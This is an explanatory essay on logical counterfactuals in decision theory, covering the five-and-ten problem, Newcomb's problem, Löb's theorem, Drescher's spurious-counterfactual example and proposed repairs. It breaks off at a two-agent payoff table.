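# Logical counterfactuals and the agent that concludes its own imagined choice is best

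## What it means to ask what a fixed program would otherwise have done

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. In most versions, the agent considers what would happen if it took each action, then picks the one with the best outcome. But a deterministic program run on a fixed input has only one possible output, just as 7 × 8 has only one value. When the agent is such a program, asking what would happen if it gave a different output means asking about something impossible. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a program's output or a mathematical fact were different from what it must be.

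The usual way to choose an action is to work out the expected utility of each available action (utility is a number for how good an outcome is) and take the highest. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask what this means for a deterministic decision procedure (a program or rule that takes a description of a situation and returns one action) in a deterministic world. Such a procedure will select exactly one action, so to score the others, the agent has to model a world in which a deterministic part does something that it does not do. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory theory of how to construct such a model.

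### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is deliberately trivial. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they act on, write the situation as two programs. The agent program A returns 5 or 10. The world program U calls A and computes the payoff:

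```
U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

Here A() is the action that A returns, and U() is the money that results. Each program has access to the other's source code, and A also has access to its own through a programming trick called quining. So A can read all of U, including the part that is A.

The brackets after U are empty because U takes no input, and this causes much of the trouble. If U were a function of the agent's action, A could put in 5, put in 10, and compare the results. Someone playing a video game is in that position, because the game takes button presses and returns pictures, and the player is outside it. But the bill the agent takes is a fact about U itself, determined by A's code.

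Suppose that A returns 5 and has worked this out by reading its own code. It must now calculate what it would have got for taking the ten. The answer is obviously ten dollars. The problem is to define "if I took the ten" so that this answer is true and all others are false.

In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is a material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. It is therefore true whenever P is false. Since A returns 5, "A() = 10" is false, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" is true. But "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is also true, as is the same sentence with any other payoff.

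We can derive the sensible sentence without consulting A's code, by assuming that A() = 10 and reading the result from the first line of U. We would like to keep the sentence derived this way and discard the others. But the truth of a material conditional doesn't depend on how it was derived, and an agent that can prove that it returns 5 can also prove the sentence with the zero. A spurious counterfactual is a misleading conditional of this kind, which is true or provable only because the agent does not take the action. An agent that searches for proofs about its own payoffs can end up taking the five dollars because it has proved one.

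Probability theory offers a different reading. Instead of asking what is true if A takes the ten, the agent asks how probable each payoff is given that A takes the ten. The definition of conditional probability turns this into a fraction:

P(U() = 10 | A() = 10) = P(U() = 10 and A() = 10) / P(A() = 10)

If an agent is certain that it will return 5, it gives "A() = 10" probability zero. Any probability conditional on "A() = 10" is then 0/0, which is undefined, so conditional probability gives no answer where the material conditional gave too many. Standard Bayesian models can't avoid this problem, because they assign probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a known program returns. Demski and Garrabrant add that a more limited reasoner can have the same problem, since it too may find out what it is going to do.

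Because hardware can fail, no real machine can be quite certain of its own behavior. That uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but not sensible. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost sure to take the worse action and will take the better one only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. In the example with the two bills, suppose that A takes the ten only when a particle has damaged the machine, and that resetting a damaged machine costs eight dollars. Given that A takes the ten, the agent should expect 10 − 8 = 2 dollars; given that it takes the five, it should expect 5. So it takes the five. The calculation is correct as a piece of probability, but it counts the cost of resetting a damaged machine against the value of the ten-dollar bill.

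### Why anyone worries about this

People do not get stuck choosing between two banknotes, and it would be odd to expect a well-built machine to. Demski and Garrabrant, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies the theory of advanced AI, agree. They say they are not predicting that future systems will cause harm by reasoning badly about counterfactuals. They use the example to show that our understanding of choice is flawed if it breaks down when everything about the world is known and the only task is to pick the larger sum. An agent that can read its own code is the clearest case because its self-knowledge can be exact. Soares and Fallenstein, at the same institute five years earlier, had put the practical motive first. They argued that if nobody can state what the best decision is even in theory, nobody is in a good position to trust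 a powerful system that approximates it.

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that they will take the ten and wonders what taking the five would be like. The answer may be absurd ("I'd have to be blind!"), but it does no harm because the five still looks worse. A formal agent can instead know that it is taking the five and make absurd predictions about the ten, and nothing in its reasoning shows that it is taking the worse option.

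The whole puzzle may come from the way people set it up. Someone who writes down U and then tries out different agents in it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and from outside, the right answer is obvious. Perhaps, then, there are no correct counterfactuals, only the ones that an agent makes up. Demski and Garrabrant take this possibility seriously, but reply that calling counterfactuals subjective does not remove the mystery, since intelligent agents do *something* when they decide, and a theory ought to be able to say what. The reply is fair, though it asks for a little less than the original question did. A method of imagining alternatives that leads to good choices would be enough, even if it left open whether there is a fact about what A would have earned.

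### Learning and supposing

Philosophers of language have long separated two things that "if" can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The first sentence is true. Somebody shot Kennedy, so anyone who *learns* that it wasn't Oswald should conclude that it was someone else. The second is, as far as anyone knows, false. Anyone who thinks Oswald acted alone and *supposes* that he had not fired should imagine Kennedy leaving Dallas alive. Linguists call the first sentence an indicative conditional and the second a subjunctive or counterfactual conditional. To evaluate the first, we add the news to everything we already believe, including that Kennedy was shot. To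 evaluate the second, we give up some of those beliefs and work out what would have happened next.

The two bills divide in the same way. An agent that learned that it had taken the ten, after proving that it would take the five, ought to conclude that its hardware had failed or its proof was wrong. An agent that merely supposes taking the ten should leave the hardware alone and think about the ten dollars. The cosmic-ray calculation goes astray because it answers the question about learning. (Grammar is only a rough guide here. If the FBI had narrowed the suspects to Oswald and one Jones, its director could truly say "if Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones", which is subjunctive in form and still a remark about evidence.)

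Supposing needs its own rules for deciding which beliefs to give up. The most popular account among philosophers, due mainly to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On this account, "If P were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in all the worlds where P is true that are closest to the actual one, where closeness usually means similarity. To work out what would have happened if a glass had fallen, we consider worlds much like ours except that the glass falls, and ignore those in which bubble wrap appears around it from nowhere.

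Another account, which computer scientists favor, uses causal graphs. Such a graph has a variable for each relevant event, an arrow from each cause to its effects, and equations that fix how each variable depends on its causes. To evaluate a supposition, we delete the arrows leading into the variable in question, set that variable to the supposed value, and recompute everything downstream. For the two bills, a graph with one arrow from "action" to "payoff" gives the right answer, since setting the action to 10 makes the payoff 10.

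Neither account was made for impossible suppositions. A *machine* running A might hand over the ten if a transistor failed, but the *program* A, run correctly on this input, cannot return 10 when its code makes it return 5, any more than 7 × 8 could have been 54. No possible world contains that outcome, so there are no closest worlds to examine. "All of the closest worlds where A returns 10 are worlds where the payoff is zero" is then true because it has no counterexample, and so is the same sentence with any other payoff. The closest-worlds account therefore has the same defect as the material conditional, which it was supposed to improve on. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles, and they disagree about whether any of them are false.

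Causal graphs have a different limitation, which is that they represent events, and a fact about what a program returns is not an event whose causes can be cut away. The graph can include the agent's physical action instead, though Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors and no single part labeled "the action". Even in a well-drawn graph, changing the physical action does not change the logical fact of what the program returns. This does not matter for the two bills, but it matters a great deal when something else in the world also depends on that fact.

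### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of that kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly accurate predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all this but not what the forecast was.

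*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts two lines of reasoning that Nozick saw, both of which seem valid. First, if an agent takes both boxes, the predictor very probably foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. Second, the predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains.

Evidential decision theory follows the first line. It scores an action by the outcome to expect *given that* the agent takes it, which is the conditional probability of the previous example. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Then:

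- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The theory recommends taking one box by a wide margin. As *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) explains, it requires only that the million be sufficiently more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. With these payoffs, any predictive accuracy above 50.05 percent is enough.

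Causal decision theory follows the second line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it takes the dependence of outcomes on options to be causal rather than merely evidential. The choice cannot causally affect whether the opaque box is full, so the agent should use the same probability *p* that it contains $1,000,000 whichever option it considers. Taking one box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the theory recommends taking both. In a causal graph, surgery on the action node does not change the prediction.

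Some philosophers have doubted that anyone could reasonably hold the beliefs that the problem requires. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) answers with a detailed analysis of how a predictor could achieve significant accuracy, and finds it plausible that people could face such a decision. For programs the doubt hardly arises, since a predictor that has the agent's code can simply run it. Let A return 1 for one box and 2 for both:

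```
U():
    if A() = 1:  box := 1,000,000
    else:        box := 0
    if A() = 1:  return box
    else:        return box + 1,000
```

The first pair of lines is the prediction and the second pair is the choice. If A returns 1, U returns 1,000,000; if A returns 2, U returns 1,000. The program A occurs twice in the world, and both occurrences must return the same value. A causal agent changes the later one and holds the earlier one fixed, so it evaluates a world in which the same program returns 1 in one place and 2 in another. An evidential agent changes both together, but once it has read its own code and knows what it will return, its probabilities conditional on the other action are again 0/0.

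Defenders of the causal answer do not regard this as a refutation. Soares and Fallenstein report that in a closely related case, where two copies of one program must each cooperate or defect without communicating, many decision theorists hold that defecting is rational even though both copies would do better by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein themselves think the answer depends on who is asking. In their view, someone who could reprogram one copy after the copying should make it defect, but someone writing the code that both copies will run should not make it defect. For an agent that *is* its code, the second standpoint seems to be the relevant one. Taking it means asking what would follow if the program returned something else everywhere it runs.

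### Löb's theorem

The remaining tool is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, one can use PA to reason about what programs return and about what PA itself can prove. Logicians write □P for "P is provable", which here means provable in PA.

Everything that PA proves is true of the whole numbers. One might therefore expect PA to prove, for any sentence P, that if P is provable then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it almost never does. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA already proves P. PA can also prove this fact about itself, which in symbols is:

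□(□P → P) → □P

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked three years earlier. Kurt Gödel had studied a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable" and shown that PA cannot prove it, which makes it true. Henkin asked about the opposite sentence, "I am provable". It would be true if it had a proof and false if it had none, and either seemed possible. PA proves that this sentence, H, is equivalent to □H, so it proves □H → H. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves H, which makes H true.

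The theorem requires a proof of □P → P, but it is easy to drop the formula's outer box and assume that the truth of □P → P is enough to give P. Eliezer Yudkowsky built a puzzle on that mistake in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, where it leads to a "proof" that 2 = 1. The sentence "if 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1" is true, because it is a material conditional and PA does not prove that 2 = 1. But PA cannot prove the conditional, so the theorem does not apply.

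MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes Patrick LaVictoire as saying that Löb's theorem, a result about arithmetic, keeps turning up in work on agents because it illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The theorem says that a proof of "if P is provable, then P" can be turned into a proof of P. For ordinary mathematical statements, the first proof is no easier to find than the second. It can be easier when P is about the action of an agent that acts on what it proves. Suppose the agent's code ensures that if it finds a proof of P, it acts in a way that makes P true. Then "if P is provable, then P" follows from the code, and by Löb's theorem P is provable, whether or not it describes a sensible thing to do.

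## Drescher's example: an agent that infers a worse action must be better

An agent can misjudge an action it will not take just by knowing that it chooses well, without proving anything about its own code. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist whose book *Good and Real* (2006) tries to reconcile genuine choice with a mechanical universe, gave a small example in an online discussion in 2009. An agent has actions A1 through An, and each action's value is its number. The agent first considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it considers A6. Because it knows that it maximizes utility and that another action is worth 7, it infers that if it chooses A6, A6 must be worth at least 7.

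Take n = 7, so that A7 is the best action available. The agent's reasoning is then:

1. I choose an action only if no available action is worth more.
2. A7 is available and is worth 7.
3. Suppose that I choose A6.
4. Then no available action is worth more than A6 (from 1 and 3).
5. So A6 is worth at least 7 (from 2 and 4).
6. But A6 is worth 6.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. Every step is valid, and lines 1, 2 and 6 are true of this agent, so the supposition that it chooses A6 must be false. The argument correctly proves that the agent will not choose A6. The agent goes wrong when it treats line 5 as an estimate of what A6 would bring. Drescher's inference is this step from "I choose the best action" and "suppose I choose this one" to "this one is at least as good as the others".

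Drescher's agent can produce a spurious counterfactual from only a general fact about how it chooses and the value of one alternative. It doesn't have to work out what its own code returns, as the agent with the two bills did.

### What the agent does with the contradiction

The agent might keep line 5 and discard line 6. It then scores A6 at 7 or more, which is at least as good as A7. The same argument works for A5 through A1, since choosing any of them would also imply that it was worth at least 7. If the agent records 7 for each, all seven actions are tied. An agent that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list then takes A1 and gets 1 instead of 7.

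The damage depends on the order in which the agent considers the actions. If it starts from A1 and uses only the values it has already worked out, it infers that A2 is worth at least 1, that A3 is worth at least 2, and so on up to A7, which is worth at least 6. These bounds are all true, and the agent chooses A7. The actions are the same in both cases, so the agent can't be learning what they are worth from the inference.

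An agent that accepts both that A6 is worth 6 and that A6 is worth at least 7 is in a worse position, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. From "A6 is worth at least 7", it can infer "either A6 is worth at least 7 or A6 is worth a million". Since A6 is worth 6, the first half is false, so A6 is worth a million. It can prove in the same way that A6 is worth nothing.

A reader commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to Drescher, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), asked whether relevance logic had already solved the problem. Relevance logic requires premises to have some bearing on the conclusion, so a contradiction does not imply everything. That would stop the agent from proving that A6 is worth a million, but not from reaching line 5, because the premises of line 5 bear on it directly.

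### The road and the roof

Yudkowsky mentions an everyday version of the mistake, which is to think that deciding to cross a road makes it safe. A careful pedestrian can truly say that she crosses only when it is safe, so she might infer that if she crosses now, it must be safe. But her rule is true only because she looks at the traffic first, and if she uses the rule instead of looking, it will soon stop being true.

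The same inference is fine when it concerns something that has happened. Yudkowsky imagines that the agent briefly forgets its choice, and that someone trustworthy then says it chose A6. The agent should conclude that it had calculated a higher expected utility for A6. This is learning rather than supposing, the same distinction that separated the two sentences about Oswald. The pedestrian's mistake is to reason this way when she is only supposing. The difference shows in English grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is odd to say "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced", but not "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced". An agent that has already settled on A7 is in the position of someone who knows that Bob never danced.

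Khoo's *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited* adapts an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson that closely resembles the road example. Smith is standing on the roof of a twenty-story building with only concrete below. He is rational, does not want to die, and can see that there is no net, so he does not jump. A relieved friend says, "If Smith had jumped, he would have died." Beth disagrees. She says Smith would have jumped only if there had been a net, so if he had jumped, he would have lived.

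Beth's conclusion is a backtracking counterfactual. She reasons from the supposed jump back to what would have led to it, then forward to the result, which Khoo compares to detective work. On the ordinary reading, we keep history as it was, with bare concrete below, add the jump, and see what follows. Beth's argument has the same structure as Drescher's inference. She combines a true premise about how Smith decides with a supposition about what he does, and concludes that circumstances favored the jump.

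Khoo accepts that both readings exist but argues that the ordinary one is the default. Beth's argument, however good, does not show that the friend was wrong to feel relieved. He also cites an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues (2013), in which one event caused two others, either of which was enough to cause a fourth. All four had occurred. Some participants immediately judged whether the fourth event would have occurred without one of the two middle events. Their answers averaged 0.5 on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). Others first had to say whether the original cause would still have occurred, and their answers to the question about the fourth event averaged 0. Thinking about causes first seems to encourage backtracking. It is therefore riskier for an agent to ask why it would choose A6 before asking what A6 would bring.

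Detective work does not always lead to the conclusion that there was a net, either. Khoo notes that Smith might instead have grown up depressed and jumped because he wanted to die. Similarly, an agent that chose A6 might have had different goals, misjudged A7 or malfunctioned. Line 5 follows only because the agent does not consider any of these explanations.

Lewis, whose closest-worlds account appeared above, deliberately set backtracking aside. In his view, the closest worlds in which Smith jumps are exactly like ours until shortly before the jump, when a small violation of the laws of nature leads him to jump. No second violation puts a net below him, so he dies. If we treat Drescher's agent as a machine, his account gives the right answer. In the closest worlds where the agent takes A6, something small goes wrong inside it, and it gets 6.

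Backtracking conditionals are a bad guide for someone making a choice. If Smith used Beth's conditional to decide whether to jump from his ledge, he would treat his own good sense as a reason to jump. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, defines the acts an agent can perform as those that some available decision would bring about, and adds that we should probably exclude backtracking readings of "would" here.

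Drescher can't exclude them so easily, because he needs some reasoning from acts to the past. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he assumes a deterministic universe and defines a property that the universe has at a given moment if the laws of physics lead from its state then to his right hand being up a billion years later. If he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had this property, he need only raise his hand. Raising it doesn't change or cause the past, but it would be silly to keep his hand down just because the past is out of reach. He uses the same reasoning to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

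So Drescher needs a principle that allows the inference about the hand and forbids the one about the road. One difference is that the link between raising his hand and the past holds however he comes to raise it, while the link between crossing and safety holds only as long as the pedestrian keeps looking. A program would need this difference stated as a rule it can apply, and Drescher says he has no formal theory of what "would be" the case "if" he acted.

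### If the agent doubts that it maximizes

Drescher's inference requires the agent to know that it chooses the best action, and real agents have some reason to doubt that they do. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that we are imperfectly reliable at identifying our own credences, utilities and available acts, and therefore at identifying what decision theory prescribes. If Drescher's agent allows even a small chance that it makes mistakes, the contradiction disappears. When it supposes that it chooses A6, it concludes that it made a mistake and that A6 is still worth 6.

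That works because the agent is certain of the values. When it is not, a little self-doubt hardly helps. Suppose that the road is safe half the time, and that the pedestrian crosses on 99 percent of the occasions when it is safe and on 1 percent of those when it is not. Then:

P(safe | she crosses) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

Before she looks, the road is 50 percent likely to be safe. If she evaluates crossing by the probability that the road is safe given that she crosses, she treats it as 99 percent likely to be safe, and if she then crosses without looking, she walks into danger half the time. A defender of evidential decision theory can reply that once she has looked, her decision to cross gives her no further evidence about the traffic. That seems right, but it does not help a pedestrian who knows her record and has not yet looked.

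Imagining the worse action as a mistake also causes problems. Schwarz describes a person who will be rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. She can't make herself close them unintentionally, so she sensibly decides to keep them open. But given that decision, if her eyes did close, it would probably be unintentional, so closing them looks attractive under both evidential and causal decision theory. Schwarz uses the case to show that "closing my eyes" can be too broad a description of an option.

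If Drescher's agent imagines taking A6 by accident, it also imagines whatever usually accompanies accidents, such as the repair bill in the cosmic-ray example. Specifying that the act is intentional avoids this, but if the agent imagines taking A6 after proper deliberation, it reintroduces the premise that its deliberation picks the best action.

Uncertainty about whether it maximizes is a poor remedy for a program that can read its own code, because the program may find out that it does.

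### If the agent may not use what it knows

An agent could know that it maximizes and still ignore this fact while it imagines choosing A6. Drescher observes that this removes the contradiction, and the agent can then infer that A6 is worth 6. If it instead ignores the fact that A6 is worth 6, it can infer that A6 is worth at least 7.

Schwarz raises a similar point in his review of functional decision theory, a later theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. They assume that an agent who follows the theory is certain that she follows it, and that this certainty stays fixed under every supposition. Schwarz guesses that they have a reason for this, but complains that they do not give it. He points out that some possible agents choose the other option in the same problem, and he does not see why it would matter if those agents follow some other theory.

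Several proposed fixes use this idea. Yudkowsky cuts the decision off from its causes before working out the consequences. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, evaluates A6 by running the world with a program that just returns A6. Another suggestion is to keep the imagined agent's beliefs separate from the real agent's. Each fix requires deciding what else the agent should leave out.

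Drescher's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma shows why this is difficult. In the version in his talk, two players choose without communicating. Each gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Each player can find the correct answer and knows the other can too. Drescher reasons that because he solves the problem correctly, if he were to cooperate, cooperating would be what correct solvers do, so his opponent would cooperate too.

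Here he uses a fact about how he chooses while supposing that he makes a particular choice, just as the agent does with A6. An agent that forgot everything about how it chooses would avoid overvaluing A6, but it would also lose its reason to expect cooperation. To get the $99, it has to remember "we both solve this problem in the same way" while forgetting "our way of solving it finds the best action". It is harder to explain why this combination is correct than to see why it is convenient.

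### If the agent may not predict its own act

Drescher's agent knows the values and knows that it maximizes, so it can predict that it will not choose A6. Some philosophers deny that an agent can make such predictions while it deliberates. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of decision should not assign probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing among. Isaac Levi defended the same thesis, usually known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

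One of their arguments is that a bet on your own choice gives you a new reason to make that choice. This is a problem for the many theorists who measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the bets she will accept on it. Suppose Drescher's agent can pay 0.5 for a ticket that pays 2 if it chooses A6. If it buys the ticket and chooses A6, it gets 6 + 2 − 0.5 = 7.5, more than the 7 it gets from A7 without a ticket. So it buys the ticket however improbable it thought A6 was beforehand, and we can't infer from the purchase what it expected to do.

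Another of Levi's arguments comes closer to Drescher's example. If an agent is certain that it will choose well, and knows which actions are good, then it is certain that it won't take any of the others. An action it is certain not to take is not a real possibility for it, so only the good actions remain as options and a theory of choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi concluded that a deliberating agent can't assume that it will choose rationally.

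James Joyce replied in 2002 that the betting argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. If bets interfere with a belief, that is a reason to measure it differently rather than deny that it exists. Joyce also argued that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling, which would explain how it can hold them and still regard itself as free. Wlodek Rabinowicz also concluded that year that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction, and Alan Hájek defended the practice in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). People certainly seem to predict their own choices while deliberating, as when someone who nearly always orders the fish opens the menu and still has some idea of what she will have.

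Act probabilities can also be useful to the theorist. Schwarz works in Richard Jeffrey's framework, which treats an agent's acts as propositions, just like states of the world and outcomes. He sees an advantage in being able to model how a rational agent's beliefs change as it deliberates. Drescher was relaxed about whether a correct algorithm would revise a coin-flip choice between two equally poor options after learning what it had chosen. He said it would do so "only if it has nothing more productive to do with its remaining time."

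Even if Levi and Spohn are right to ban act probabilities, the ban would not stop the pedestrian from inferring that crossing is safe. If 99 of every 100 past crossings were safe, her record gives her the probability of safety given that she crosses, and she doesn't need to know how likely she is to cross. Levi's stronger requirement, that she not assume she will choose well, would block the inference, but it is hard to impose on a program that can read in its own code that it maximizes.

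### Metacircular decision theory

Drescher used his example to introduce his own proposal. He thought that decision theories differ in which facts they let an agent use when it imagines an action. Under causal decision theory, the agent may use the laws of physics as they apply to the future, and facts about the past and present except those about its internal decision-making. If it may also use facts about the future, it becomes a fatalist, because it then holds fixed what it will do. According to Drescher, leaving unspecified which facts the agent may use gives evidential decision theory.

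In metacircular decision theory, the agent also chooses which facts to leave out of its reasoning. For each set of facts it considers leaving out, it works out which action it would then choose and how well that would turn out, and it adopts the set that leads to the best outcome. It repeats this procedure until the result stops changing. Drescher added the requirement that the chosen action be consistent with everything the agent knows. Without this requirement, he noted, the agent could still choose A6, because if it left out the true value of A6, it could go on believing that A6 was worth at least 7. The requirement rules out that selection, so the agent instead leaves out the fact that it maximizes and takes A7.

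In Newcomb's problem, the agent compares two selections of beliefs to keep. If it keeps the fact that its code is equivalent to the predictor's simulation and leaves out what either of them chooses, it takes one box and expects $1,000,000. If it leaves out the equivalence and keeps its beliefs about what the predictor has already done, it takes both boxes and can expect only $1,000 from an accurate predictor. The agent adopts the first selection because its expected payoff is higher.

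Yudkowsky objected that "leads to the best outcome" is a claim about what would happen if the agent adopted one selection or another. The agent needs a decision theory to evaluate that claim before it has finished choosing one. Suppose it starts as a causal decision theorist and applies Drescher's procedure at seven in the morning. A predictor that scans it at half past seven will examine the revised agent, so the revision can cause that predictor to fill the box. The revision cannot affect a predictor that scanned the agent at half past six. The agent therefore decides to take one box from the later predictor and both boxes from the earlier one. When it applies the procedure again, it finds no reason to change that decision.

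This policy is stable, but it is not the one Drescher wanted. An agent that started from a different theory might settle on a different policy, or perhaps keep switching between policies. Yudkowsky concluded that Drescher had a useful test of whether a decision theory recommends its own adoption, but not yet a complete theory. The objection seems decisive against the proposal as Drescher stated it. His calculation for Newcomb's problem gives $1,000,000 only if the agent already thinks that adopting a different selection of facts would go along with a different prediction, and causal decision theorists deny that it would.

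Drescher conceded graciously. He called his proposal "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct" and said that Yudkowsky's theory looked more promising than any other he knew of, including his own. He agreed that Yudkowsky's theory avoids the mistake about A6, which he had meant only as a simple illustration of the need to say what an agent holds fixed. He still wanted a criterion for comparing theories. He argued that people seem to choose by imagining the consequences of their actions, so they would need to be persuaded that adopting a new theory was for the best, even if a predictor had examined them beforehand.

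Drescher was also unsure whether counterfactuals about mathematics were even coherent. If the agent is a program, "suppose that I choose A6" is one of these. He thought counterfactual reasoning made sense for events in a universe with suitable physical laws, although he knew of no worked-out theory of it that convinced him.

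## Marking the imagined world as hypothetical

An agent doesn't have to believe everything that its imagined self believes. When Drescher's agent supposes that it chooses A6, it can treat "A6 is best" as only the imagined agent's opinion and go on believing that A6 is worth 6. This is probably the most natural repair for Drescher's inference, and it works on his example. But it relies on an unstated rule about what the agent can assume in the imagined world and what it can conclude from it, and that rule is hard to state.

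### Use and mention

The proposal comes from the comments on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, where a reader suggested that the agent was confusing use with mention. We use a word to talk about the world, and mention it when we talk about the word itself. "Paris is in France" uses the city's name, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. Similarly, an agent that notes "if I had chosen A6, I would have believed that A6 was best" is only mentioning a belief. If it then ranks A6 above A7, it is using the belief.

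The reader compared this to simulating a piece of paper with "1+1=3" written on it. Running the simulation gives nobody a reason to believe that 1+1=3, even if it contains a confused copy of the person running it who does. The reader therefore thought the imagined agent needed no special restrictions on its inferences, as long as the real agent kept the imagined agent's conclusions separate from its own. Most of the imagined agents would be wrong about which action was best, but this would do no harm.

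Wei Dai made a similar suggestion by comparing the agent's assumption to data on a program's stack, which holds a subroutine's temporary data until the subroutine finishes. While Dai's agent predicts what would follow from choosing A6, it assumes that A6 has a higher expected utility than A7. Once the agent has its prediction, the assumption "pops off the stack and goes away". A separate routine then calculates the utility of the predicted events. Dai could not find a step at which the agent would draw Drescher's conclusion in a form that caused problems.

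Neither of them wrote out a full procedure, but their remarks suggest this one:

1. Open a labeled world.
2. Assume, inside that world, that I choose action Ai.
3. Derive what happens there.
4. Close the world, keeping the outcome and discarding everything else.
5. Score the outcome with my real utility function.

The agent does this for every action and takes the one with the highest score. In the labeled world for A7, it derives a payoff of 7, so it scores A7 at 7. In the labeled world for A6, the imagined agent believes that A6 is worth at least 7, but the payoff rule (each action's value is its number) gives it 6. The real agent scores A6 at 6 and discards the imagined agent's belief. It therefore takes A7, and it no longer matters which action it considers first.

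### What remains when the world closes

A standard method in logic is to assume P, derive Q, and then drop the assumption. This leaves the conditional "if P, then Q", which holds whether or not P is true. Drescher's agent assumes that it chooses A6 and derives that A6 is worth at least 7. When it closes the labeled world, it drops the assumption but keeps the conditional "if I choose A6, then A6 is worth at least 7".

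The label stops the agent from believing outright that A6 is worth at least 7. But the agent can still go wrong without that belief, because it ranks its actions using conditionals. It compares what it gets if it chooses A6 with what it gets if it chooses A7.

Drescher's premise was that the agent *does* maximize, which is stronger than saying that it thinks it does. If the premise is true in the labeled world, then A6 is worth at least 7 there, whatever anyone in that world believes. This answers the objection that "at least 7" was only the imagined agent's opinion, so the agent should not have exported it. The piece of paper is a poor comparison, because nothing in the simulation makes the sum true.

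The result therefore depends on which facts the agent puts into the labeled world along with "I choose A6":

| Facts in the labeled world | Payoff the agent can derive for A6 |
|---|---|
| The payoff rule | 6 |
| "I maximize" and "A7 is worth 7" | At least 7 |
| The payoff rule and "I maximize" | Any number at all |
| The payoff rule and "I believe that I maximize" | 6 |

If the labeled world includes both the payoff rule and "I maximize", it contains the original contradiction, so the agent can again derive that it receives a million. Exporting only the outcome doesn't block this conclusion, because receiving a million is an outcome. An agent that stops at the first payoff it derives might export either 6 or a million.

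The reader's proposal amounts to the last row, which gives the right answer. The agent gets that answer only if it treats "I maximize" as a mere belief of the imagined agent, even though it knows the statement is true of itself. Marking the imagined world as hypothetical does not make the agent treat the statement this way.

Yudkowsky replied along these lines, accepting the proposal as one possible approach but saying it would then require defining what counts as use and what counts as mention when an agent infers facts about the universe. He wanted formal rules for which inferences the agent may make, and cited causal graphs as an example of the precision he had in mind. The reader still thought that keeping the levels apart was enough. Yudkowsky's demand seems reasonable, because an agent can keep the levels apart in all four rows of the table and still get three different answers.

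### Running a copy

Running a copy of itself might let the agent avoid the contradiction, since it would derive no sentences about the copy and so no inconsistent ones, but an exact copy wouldn't show what happens if the agent takes A6. The agent is deterministic and returns A7 on this problem, so the copy would also return A7. To simulate taking A6, the agent has to alter the copy, and it needs to know what to alter and what to leave alone.

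An exact copy might not return anything, either. If the agent decides by running a copy of itself in each of seven labeled worlds, each copy will open seven more worlds to make its own decision. There are 49 worlds at the second level and 343 at the third, and the process never ends. Yudkowsky suggests in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that, to stop this kind of regress, an agent may have to separate an imagined choice from the deliberation behind it.

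### Why the agent needs the assumption

A stricter rule would forbid the imagined agent from inferring anything about why it chose A6. That would stop Drescher's inference, but Dai wanted his agent to assume that A6 was better so that it would predict that a very similar agent about to make the same decision would also choose A6.

Suppose that two similar agents each choose A6 or A7 without communicating. Each receives the number of its action, plus 3 if both choose A6:

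| | The other chooses A6 | The other chooses A7 |
|---|---|---|
| I choose A6 | 9 | 6 |
| I choose A7 | 7 | 7 |

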